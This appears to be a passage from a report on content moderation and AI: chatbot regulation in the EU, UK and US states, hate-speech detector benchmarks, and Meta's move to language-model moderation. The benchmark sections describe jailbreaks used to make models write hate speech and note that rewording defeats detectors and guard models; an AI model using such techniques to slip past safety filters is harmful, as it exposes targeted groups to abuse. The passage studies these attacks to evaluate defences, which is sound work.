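The designation clearly applies to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but it is less clear whether it covers ordinary conversation. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives the example of someone who asks for the names of candidates in a local election. The Act should now cover the answer, but may not cover a discussion about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway. The full decision was still unpublished in early September, so outsiders could not tell how broadly the Commission meant the designation to apply.

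The choice of label also affects individual users. The Act requires hosting services, which store material at users' request, to give reasons for their moderation decisions. Online platforms, which also make that material public, must offer internal appeals. The Act does not state whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is, because it stores queries. They add that ChatGPT is partly a platform, since people can build custom versions of it for others. If they are right, a user whose prompt ChatGPT blocks has a much stronger claim to an explanation. Otherwise, the user benefits from OpenAI's risk assessments and audits but has no personal right to reasons or an appeal under these provisions.

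Platforms have limited liability for illegal content because users supply it. The Next Web pointed out that calling ChatGPT a platform would have extended this protection to text written by OpenAI's own model. Some lawyers doubted that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) fitted such a product. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT did not seem to belong in any of the Act's three main categories.

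Britain has a clearer gap. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. Two chatbots can therefore give the same dangerous answer about suicide but have different legal duties if only one searches the web. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers extend the rules to AI services, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Ministers have not yet used this power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on 8 December about which services to include and what to require of them, as announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). It closes on 26 January 2027, and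 the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Twelve states have passed laws on them, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that New York requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Violations can cost $15,000 a day, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes. California also regulates what chatbots write, requiring operators to have a protocol to prevent them from producing content about suicide or self-harm, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target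 Companion AI and Mental Health*. From January 2027, people in Oregon and Washington will be able to sue providers directly.

Tobey and colleagues found four themes in most of these laws: disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, protection of minors, crisis response and a ban on posing as a licensed professional. The themes do not include giving users reasons for blocked messages or a way to appeal. Coverage also varies with each state's definition of a companion chatbot. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

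### Whether machine-written text needs its own rules

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, argue that platforms should apply the same rules to a text whoever or whatever wrote it. One of their examples is the claim that Berkeley geologists recommend eating a small rock every day, adapted from an answer by Google's AI search summaries. If one user invents that sentence and another copies it from a chatbot, readers who don't know where it came from are equally likely to believe either post. A rule against dangerous misinformation should therefore treat both posts alike.

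Fisher and colleagues also consider two alternatives. One is to ban all machine-generated content, which they reject because platforms could not detect it reliably and would lose valuable material, such as plain summaries of legal documents. The other is to write special policies for it, but these tend to cover only the danger that prompted them. Meta once banned misleading AI-made videos of people saying things they had never said, but the ban did not cover fake audio, or videos of people doing things they had never done. To close every gap, a platform would have to copy its entire rulebook for generated content, so it could simply apply its existing rules instead.

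The objection about detection is weaker now than in 2024, at least for long texts written entirely by a model, but the main argument does not depend on it. Britain already follows the same principle, since Ofcom regulates AI-generated posts exactly as it regulates human ones.

The best argument for separate rules is that some texts do damage because a machine wrote them. On a forum for bereaved parents, "I lost my son last year, and this is what helped" may comfort readers if it is true, but the same words are a deception if somebody had a chatbot write them to collect votes. Volume is another concern, as Gilbert and the moderators at arXiv found. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, an early study of the problem. The moderators' communities had restricted AI-generated content for practical and ideological reasons,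 but the methods they relied on to detect it were slow and inaccurate.

Defenders of a single set of rules for human and AI text can answer part of this objection. Fisher and colleagues accept that readers have an interest in knowing the source of a text, and they support labels. A forum could also ban invented testimony and mass posting by anyone. But neutral rules have drawbacks too. For example, arXiv's ban on unpublished review papers also disadvantaged human authors.

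Fisher and colleagues are right that platforms should apply the same rules to human and AI-generated text when it contains hate speech, threats or encouragement of self-harm, because the injury comes from the words. Communities can still reasonably restrict machine-written text to protect their time or the honesty of personal stories, provided that people accused of using AI can appeal. A chatbot's developer may need stricter rules than a platform, because its product writes the words and delivers them to one person, who may have just said that they want to die.

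### How much to tell a user about a block

Detailed reasons help honest users, but they also help people who want to get around the rules. If a notice names the word that triggered a filter, a person writing abuse can replace that word and post again. If it gives a score of 0.72 and a threshold of 0.70, they can keep adjusting the text until it passes.

Users reply that secrecy mostly punishes the innocent. One DALL-E user asked how anybody could know all the forbidden words when each mistake counted towards a hidden limit. A ChatGPT user described using up their message allowance while rewriting a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter. Determined evaders can find those words the same way using several accounts, so hiding the reason may only slow them down, though this gives account reviewers more time to notice them.

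Evidence from Reddit favours telling users why their posts were removed, though it is not conclusive. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million posts and found that explanations for removals reduced the odds that a user's later posts would also be removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The most obvious explanation is that users learned the rules, but some may have learned to avoid detection instead. To tell the two apart, a platform could randomly vary the detail in its notices and have moderators check the users' later posts, including those that the detector passed.

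The Digital Services Act requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", so a notice can quote the passage and name the rule without revealing the score, the threshold or a list of banned words. How much the notice helps someone evade moderation depends on the detector. Naming a banned word lets a user get around a word filter immediately, but someone who learns that a post broke the rule against threats still has to remove the threat or disguise it. Heavier penalties also require fuller explanations, so a person who has lost an account they use for work needs more detail than one who can rephrase a prompt.

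### One global policy or many local ones

Blackwell ran design workshops with 33 moderation professionals from technology companies and civil society, ranging from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. They agreed that good moderation should, among other things, be consistent and sensitive to context. Those two aims often conflict on a platform with users in a hundred countries.

In Britain many people find the word "coloured" offensive as a description of a person, but in South Africa it is the ordinary name of a large community, and many of its members use it for themselves. A global ban on the word would delete South Africans' posts about their own families, while a global exemption would leave up some posts that British users reasonably regard as racist. Blackwell concludes that companies looking for universal rules end up with vague, Western-centred policies, and that automated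 enforcement makes the problem worse. The workshops are good evidence of how the work looks to the people who do it, but 33 people's accounts cannot show how many wrong decisions a global policy causes, or whether local policies would cause fewer.

A single policy has advantages. Users can learn it once, outsiders can check it more easily, and a company with fixed rules can more easily refuse a government that wants a local ban on criticism of its leaders. Local norms can also be unjust. EFF criticises platforms for repeatedly misclassifying LGBTQ content as sexually explicit, and in some countries a policy that followed majority opinion would do this deliberately.

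Local rules take less work now that detectors can read a policy, but they are still not easy to add. An exception for South African usage would narrow an existing category, and Alibaba's detector handled that kind of edit badly. Somebody who knows how South Africans use the word also has to write the exception and test it on real posts.

A common minimum with local rules on top is probably better than either extreme. Reddit works roughly like this, with site-wide rules against threats and harassment and stricter rules in individual communities. This is harder on a network without such communities. If a woman in Cape Town uses the word in a reply to a man in Leeds, the platform has to decide whose local rule applies.

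## Controlled tests on machine-written harm

Outsiders can rarely check a company's accuracy figures, so much of the public evidence about detectors comes from controlled tests. Researchers collect texts, have people label each one harmful or harmless, and count how often a detector's classification matches the label. Most older tests used human-written text, so they did not show whether detectors would also work on the output of language models, although developers were already using detectors to filter that output.

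### HateBench and the fall on GPT-4 text

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on text from six language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open-weight models). Every model received the same six short prompts about each of 34 identity groups, three asking for something negative about the group and three for something positive or neutral. The team entered each prompt three times as written and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which produced 11,016 outputs. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful. Nine-tenths of the hateful texts came from the jailbreaks.

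The table shows results for five of the detectors. TweetHate and LFTW are free classifiers. The human-written posts come from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Each score is a macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones.

| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
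| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Perspective's score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5 text to 0.621 on GPT-4 text, and the score of OpenAI's endpoint fell almost as far. Shen and colleagues attribute the declines to GPT-4's lower fluency and wider vocabulary, and to its more frequent swearing, even in friendly text. Profanity appeared in 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 81.5 percent of the harmless texts from GPT-3.5 but only 46.3 percent of those from GPT-4.

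They conclude that detectors struggle to classify hate speech from newer models, but their results suggest a narrower problem with false positives. Perspective's false positive rate rose from 18.5 percent on GPT-3.5 text to 53.7 percent on GPT-4 text. The GPT-4 sample had 321 hateful texts and 726 harmless ones, so Perspective wrongly flagged about 390. Given that many false positives, its F1 of 0.621 implies that it caught about 98 percent of the hateful texts. The same calculation gives about 94 percent for GPT-3.5, so Perspective missed no more hate speech from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5.

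The mix of texts explains little of the fall in Perspective's score. Hateful texts made up 72 percent of the GPT-3.5 sample and 31 percent of the GPT-4 sample, but if error rates had stayed the same, this difference would have lowered the score only to about 0.84. A site that relied on Perspective would have removed many compliments containing swear words, while letting through very little of GPT-4's hate speech. TweetHate's score hardly changed, so a detector can perform well despite the swearing.

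### The 2026 replication

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the original six models and three others: GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct. Each model again produced 1,836 outputs.

| Model | Hateful outputs in HateBench | Hateful outputs in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
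| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | – | 1,253 |

GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote no hate speech in response to these prompts, which is encouraging, but this does not show that they cannot write it. Each model received 306 positive or neutral prompts without a jailbreak. GPT-5-nano gave 315 harmless answers and GPT-OSS gave 316, and both refused everything else. These counts are close to what we would see if the models answered only those 306 prompts and refused every request that was negative or included a jailbreak. The two jailbreaks came from the original study, and OpenAI appears to have blocked them in GPT-4 as well. People who want hateful text can also download Mistral-Instruct, which produced it in 68 percent of its outputs.

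The increases for the four older open-weight models are suspicious because Becker and colleagues used the same versions of these models, yet OPT's count more than doubled. The change in labelling method probably accounts for part of the difference. People labelled the original outputs, but the language model GPT-5-mini labelled nearly all the new ones, and it often mislabelled OPT's harmless texts as hateful.

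When the team reran the detectors on the original texts, the results were close to HateBench's. TweetHate again came first, with an F1 of 0.844, and Perspective scored 0.819. Detailed comparisons are harder because the replication's F1 scores appear to cover only the hateful texts. On GPT-3.5 text, for instance, Perspective's score rose from 0.878 to 0.933, but the detector had probably not improved, because its F1 on the hateful texts alone works out at about 0.93 in the original test.

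The different scoring may also explain why Perspective scored lower on the human-written posts in the replication (0.484) than in the original study (0.679). In both studies, though, every detector that the teams ran on these posts scored lower on them than on the machine-written texts as a whole. One likely reason is that six short prompts produce fairly uniform text. When Shen and colleagues plotted samples by similarity, the human-written posts were more scattered. F1 also depends on the proportion of hateful texts, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers assembled the samples.

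The replication showed how much a detector's F1 score can depend on the threshold. HateBench did not state its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues worked them out from its data after contacting the original team. They plotted each detector's F1 across a range of thresholds. TweetHate, LFTW and Detoxify did about equally well over a wide range. Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model did very well near their best threshold but worse on either side, and two smaller classifiers did well only within a narrow band. The replication used whichever threshold gave each detector its highest F1. A site cannot find that threshold for posts nobody has labelled, so these scores are nearer to the best a detector can do than to what it would do in use.

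The replication's most alarming result may also stem from its thresholds. On text about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 texts correctly and 508 wrongly, a precision of about 15 percent, and all but one of the other detectors had similar trouble. One harmless text that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome". The problem did not appear when the team reran the analysis on the original study's results, and they attribute it to their own choice of thresholds. Perspective's 595 flags exceed the 486 texts that the replication generated about each group, so they probably include human-written posts.

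Even so, the thresholds may have exposed a real weakness in how detectors handle text about gay people. Shen and colleagues found that "gay" affected the scores of Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and TweetHate more than any other word they measured. On machine-written text, Perspective's F1 was 0.667 for text about gay people and 0.933 for text about Christians.

Most of HateBench's claims held up. The better detectors still recognise most machine-written hate speech, but do worse on human-written posts. Their accuracy on machine-written hate speech depends on which model wrote it and which group it concerns. Both teams also found that deliberate rewording defeats detectors.

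The claim that newer models are harder to moderate has weaker support and rests mainly on the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Becker and colleagues write that detectors still do worse on GPT-4 and GPT-5 text, but GPT-5-nano wrote no hate speech, so the only detector errors they could have measured on its output were false alarms.

### Hostility without hateful words

HateBench's prompts mostly produced open abuse, but a post can also argue that a group is dangerous without insulting or threatening anyone. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested 12 detectors and general-purpose models on 4,745 openly hateful posts and three subtler versions of each. One version replaces the abuse with a neutral-sounding argument, such as that many institutions have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. Another makes the same argument but names the group only indirectly. The subtlest is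 a casual post with a disclaimer such as "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs".

| Version | Average share flagged | Share that annotators accepted as hostile | Average share flagged if every flag fell on an accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly hateful post | 76.8% | – | – |
| Neutral-sounding argument | 43.5% | 85% | 51% |
| Group named indirectly | 32.9% | 76% | 43% |
| Casual post with disclaimer | 21.2% | 64% | 33% |

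Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the posts with disclaimers, GPT-5-mini flagged 50 percent, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 model flagged less than 1 percent. Qwen3Guard did not follow the overall pattern, flagging 71 percent of the texts that named the group indirectly but only 58 percent of the openly hateful ones.

The raw averages exaggerate the drop. Three annotators checked 500 sets of texts and rejected more than a third of the subtlest texts because they could not infer a hostile view from them, so a detector that did not flag those texts may have been right. The last column uses the assumption most favorable to the detectors, and the drop is still large. The openly hateful posts were also unusually easy to detect, since Su and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of 11 detectors had flagged. Several of those 11 were also among the 12 systems they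 then tested.

Passing these texts is also not clearly a mistake. Su and colleagues call them policy-compliant because they contain no slur, threat or other explicit violation. A site that bans only slurs and threats should leave them up, though one that forbids calls to exclude a group might reasonably remove some. GPT-5-mini flagged 85 percent of the neutral-sounding arguments against gay people and lesbians but 20 percent of those against elites. Most sites may want the lower rate for elites, since few policies protect them.

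A detector could catch all the subtle texts by flagging every remark about a group. To test for this, the researchers mixed hostile texts with matching texts that took the opposite view. GPT-5-mini classified 73 percent correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62 percent, and GPT-OSS 55 percent, which is little better than guessing. All three had scored about 93 percent or more on HateCheck, an older set of short English test sentences. Human annotators matched the intended labels on 86 percent of a similar mix, so some of the texts were unclear, but the models did much worse.

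Models did far better when Su and colleagues spelled out the premise that a subtle post leaves unstated. With the premise added, a small Qwen model's detection rate on the posts with disclaimers rose from 23 to 92 percent. They infer that models can recognise hostility but fail to work out what a post implies. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because a premise such as "this group harms our community" is itself openly hostile and makes the post much easier to judge.

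Posts by real people show a smaller gap. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on single sentences from a collection of Twitter hate speech. The model detected 89 percent of the explicit sentences and 69 percent of the implicit ones.

### Harmful sentences in long texts

Harmful sentences are also easier to miss in a long document or thread. Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists, mostly of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and asked three small open-weight models to pick out the harmful ones. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning of the list and worst when they came at the end. They flagged about as many sentences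 as were actually harmful, but often picked harmless ones.

A site could check each sentence separately, but that causes more false alarms. On single sentences from a collection of online comments, Llama 3 caught 98 percent of the toxic ones, but only 28 percent of its flags were correct. When the sentences were in lists of up to about 1,500 tokens, the models could reach higher precision but caught a smaller share of the toxic ones. Checking sentences separately also costs more and misses the connections between them.

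These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. The lists were also artificial because their sentences were unrelated. In a real thread, the shared topic might help a model notice a harmful remark or make the remark harder to notice.

### Dialects and languages other than English

HateCheck, the set of English test sentences, tests one skill at a time, such as recognising a direct threat or a sentence that rejects a hateful claim. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The paper tests 12 models on these versions and on an earlier set in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models before any extra training.

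| Language | o3 (OpenAI) | Gemma (Google) | DeepSeek | Llama, 8 billion parameters (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Tamil | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Malay | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Mandarin | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Singlish | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Tagalog | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

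The choice of model mattered at least as much as the language. In Tagalog, for instance, o3 scored 0.83 and Llama 0.59. Lack of training data explains some of the low scores better than tone, which Ng and colleagues suggest makes languages harder for models. Pangea, a model whose developers had left Tagalog out of its multilingual training, scored only 0.54 in that language. Vietnamese is tonal, yet it was the best language for nine of the 12 models.

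The models handled slurs and direct threats well in most languages. They struggled with sentences that negate a hateful claim, and did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate speech to condemn it, such as the neighbourhood forum's post about the insult on the bus. If a detector removes such posts more often in Tagalog than in English, Tagalog speakers will find it harder to object to abuse.

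Singlish is the only dialect in the test. Gemma did worse in Singlish than in any of the other seven languages, but Llama did better. There was no matching test in standard English, so it is unclear how much the dialect lowers accuracy. Extra training on labelled posts raised Gemma's Singlish score from 0.74 to 0.86, even though the Singlish training posts came from general English-language collections. Gemma may therefore have learned more about the task than about the dialect. The same training lowered its Mandarin score from 0.77 to 0.65, possibly because the Mandarin test includes disguised spellings that were rare in the training data.

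Another remedy is to train a guard on many languages at once. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes guards trained on 1.91 million exchanges between users and chatbots in 17 languages, along with a new test set of 29,000 samples. These guards matched or outperformed existing detectors across a range of tests. But *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety in Polish, points out that the training data relies heavily on machine translation and that large gaps remain for languages such as Polish. Translated examples can teach a guard how American insults are expressed in Polish but are less likely to include insults that only Polish speakers use.

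Ng and colleagues also kept their sentences mostly to one language and left mixed ones for later work. This leaves a gap because many people in Southeast Asia switch between English and a local language within one post, sometimes to get past filters.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Developers often train detectors on public datasets or similar texts, so a good score on a public test may partly reflect memorization. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on about 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. The accuracy of one of IBM's Granite Guardian models fell much less, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent.

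Accuracy on the two sets of prompts is not directly comparable, because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, while more than a third of the public ones were harmless, and most guards rarely flag harmless prompts. Young's totals allow a rough correction. Qwen3Guard caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so it did get worse at detecting harm. The larger Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent, but it caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in either set, so its drop came almost entirely from the new set's smaller share of harmless prompts. These estimates are approximate, partly because the prompt counts listed by source add up to 100 more than the stated total.

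With 145 prompts, the margin of error is 8.2 percentage points, far too little to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The cause of the drop is less certain. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour the kinds of attack expected to succeed. If the prompts were simply harder, guards would do badly on them even if no developer had trained on the public ones. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in topic and difficulty. But Pham and colleagues also found guards unreliable on unfamiliar formats, so the general warning is probably sound.

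The instructions around a prompt can change a guard's score. Young tested five of the guards with seven templates for these instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by about 1 percentage point, while that of the smaller ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent. Some guards also sometimes failed to give a verdict. NVIDIA's guard answered the prompt as a chatbot would in 13.6 percent of its responses.

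### How good the labels are

Every score in these tests depends on the labels being right. Researchers usually check this by having several people label the same texts and measuring how often they agree. Two common statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.846 for HateBench as a whole and 0.961 for the GPT-4 texts, but only 0.610 for OPT's. Detectors also tended to score low on OPT's texts, and some of their apparent errors there may be on texts that people would disagree about too.

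Ng and colleagues had three native speakers review each translated sentence and kept it only if all three agreed on the label and found no other fault. This left 13,579 of 16,415 sentences. Agreement before filtering was already high, with a kappa of 0.85. The remaining labels are very reliable, but the filtering removed many of the borderline cases that take up moderators' time.

Texts written by language models can also fail to test what researchers intended. The same team had a model write another 19,802 test sentences, and native speakers checked 400 of them. Only 72 percent of those checked met every standard, and fewer than half of the Indonesian ones tested the intended skill. A detector might therefore score low on such sentences because the sentences are flawed.

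Labels from a language model are much cheaper than human ones but add errors. When GPT-5-mini labelled the original HateBench texts, it agreed with the human labels on 86.4 percent. Most of its mistakes were harmless texts labelled as hateful. Its F1 on hateful texts was 0.865, about the same as the best detector's overall score in HateBench, so Becker and colleagues were grading detectors against labels that were roughly as accurate as the detectors. Against these labels, a perfect detector would seem to be wrong about 13 percent of the time.

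They also checked the judge on 900 of their new texts, and it agreed with people on 87.6 percent of them. It found 92 percent of the hateful texts, but more than a fifth of those it called hateful were harmless. If those rates hold throughout, the true number of hateful texts in the replication would be about 4,300 rather than 5,054. The judge disagreed with people on 36 of OPT's 100 texts but on none of those from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS, so the finding that these two models wrote no hate speech is fairly reliable.

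Using a model to label test texts can also inflate the scores of detectors that make the same mistakes as that model. OpenAI's newer moderation model did best on the replication's new texts, which an OpenAI model had labelled. On the original texts, which people had labelled, it ranked behind TweetHate. Becker and colleagues suspect that it led on the new texts because OpenAI developed both models.

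Some researchers use a detector as the judge, which calls for the same kind of check. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots handle harmful material in tasks such as translation. For the study, two people labeled 600 chatbot answers, with high agreement (an alpha of 0.89). Perspective and the first Llama Guard matched the human labels less than 73 percent of the time, and the second and third versions of Llama Guard matched them about 80 percent of the time. A study that used any of these detectors as its judge would mislabel at least about one answer in five.

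### From test scores to live use

Nearly half of HateBench's texts are hateful, so a detector's precision would be far lower on ordinary traffic, where hate is rarer, even if its error rates stayed the same. Those rates would probably change too. Much of the harmless text that Perspective wrongly flagged was profane, and Becker and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks produce swearing even in harmless answers. Perspective would wrongly flag less text from a chatbot that seldom swears, but it might wrongly flag more on a gaming forum.

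Test texts also come without context. A moderator can check the thread, the account's earlier posts and other users' reports, any of which may show whether "you people" is a threat or a joke between friends. A detector with access to the same information might do better than its test score suggests. On the other hand, it might do worse on a live site because users can adapt their posts to the site's decisions, which a fixed test set doesn't reflect.

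A live platform may send a flagged post to a moderator, hide it at once or leave it up during an appeal, so two platforms with the same detector can expose readers to very different amounts of abuse. None of these tests measured how long harmful posts stayed up, how many people read them or how often wrongly removed posts were restored.

Test results can go out of date without anyone noticing. Becker and colleagues could not find out whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the original study. OpenAI had already retired the older moderation model that HateBench tested. Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective part of the test either.

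## Moderation records from platforms

Records from live systems cover much of what controlled tests leave out, but most come from the companies that run those systems. The biggest recent change is at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which has spent 2026 moving much of its human reviewers' work to language models.

### Meta's change to language models

Meta already relied heavily on software. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists limits on how fast an account can post, tools that find copies of material Meta has already judged, and AI that can remove a post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (December 2025) described a test in which language models did better than both the existing software and the human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta planned to switch to such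 models "over the next few years" and to use fewer people for reviews that software could easily do.

Meta (2026) announced the plan more prominently in March, with some early test results. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The new systems worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. The rules would stay the same, and Meta promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Meta would hire fewer outside contractors, but people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against account closures.

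The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks by the end of 2026, but only for certain types of content. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another summary of the same report, dates that replacement to 2025. If that is right, Meta was well into the change before the March announcement.

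Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The training data included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so the models may have picked up the reviewers' habits, good and bad. Employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta didn't measure their performance well enough. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that its main aim was to save money, although the savings reportedly run to billions of dollars.

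Meta employees made more detailed complaints to the Guardian on 25 November, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarised in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said that the AI systems often take down posts that should stay up, that they handle nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams before learning that they no longer existed.

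Employees see cases that outsiders cannot, so their account deserves some weight. But they cannot tell from individual cases how often the systems are wrong overall. Those who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also notice the failures of the systems that replaced them more than the successes.

The complaint about redress has some outside support. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells a New York Times story about Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

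Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new models' initial decisions. They still raise doubts about the appeals. The Next Web describes Hanson's appeal as automated, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that same month that people make the final decision on appeals against account closures.

### What Meta's two main figures leave out

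Meta defends the new systems mainly by citing tests in which, it says, they made on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10 percent more violations. Meta gave journalists the same two numbers in June, July and November, and in November it described them as the result of "the latest tests". To interpret the numbers, readers also need to know at least how often the humans were wrong, which posts the test included, and how the results differed by language.

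Without a baseline, Meta's two percentages don show how often the new system's removals are wrong, because both figures are relative to the human reviewers' results. Suppose reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100. With 13 percent fewer mistakes and 10 percent more violations found, the new system would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87, so about one removal in twelve would be wrong. If reviewers had instead correctly removed 700 posts and wrongly removed 300, the new system would correctly remove 770 and wrongly remove 261, and about a quarter of its removals would be wrong.

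It is also unclear which humans the systems outperformed. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If those reviewers' decisions were treated as correct, the humans who made more mistakes than the systems were presumably ordinary reviewers, perhaps contractors who had only seconds to review each post. Outperforming them would be useful, since they did much of the work, but it would not mean the system was as good as an expert with time to think.

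The sample could also change the result. Posts that users had reported would contain far more violations than a random sample, and a test on scams would be little guide to performance on hate speech. According to the March announcement, mistakes on sexual solicitation fell by more than 60 percent. If the 13 percent is an average that includes such categories, others must have improved much less, and some may have got worse.

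Averages can hide differences between languages in the same way. Suppose reviewers are wrong in 10 percent of their decisions in every language, while the new system is wrong in 8 percent of decisions in the languages that make up four-fifths of the test and 11.5 percent in the rest. The system's average error rate is 8.7 percent (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 11.5), which is exactly 13 percent fewer mistakes, but people who write in the remaining languages would see 15 percent more mistakes than before. Meta's figures and the insiders' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be correct. The claim about 98 percent of people online concerns only which languages the systems can process, not how well they process them.

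Writing as the Oversight Board's co-chairs a few days after the March announcement, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues were cautiously positive about the plan in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They expected that the new models could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data if they met Meta's goals. They also worried about bias, invented facts and fast-moving crises, and about models deciding what people may say without human rights "necessarily at their core".

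Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would answer much of the question about languages. By October the public still had little more than the two averages, and the Oversight Board was asking the public for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers when they moderate at scale.

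### Meta's regular reports

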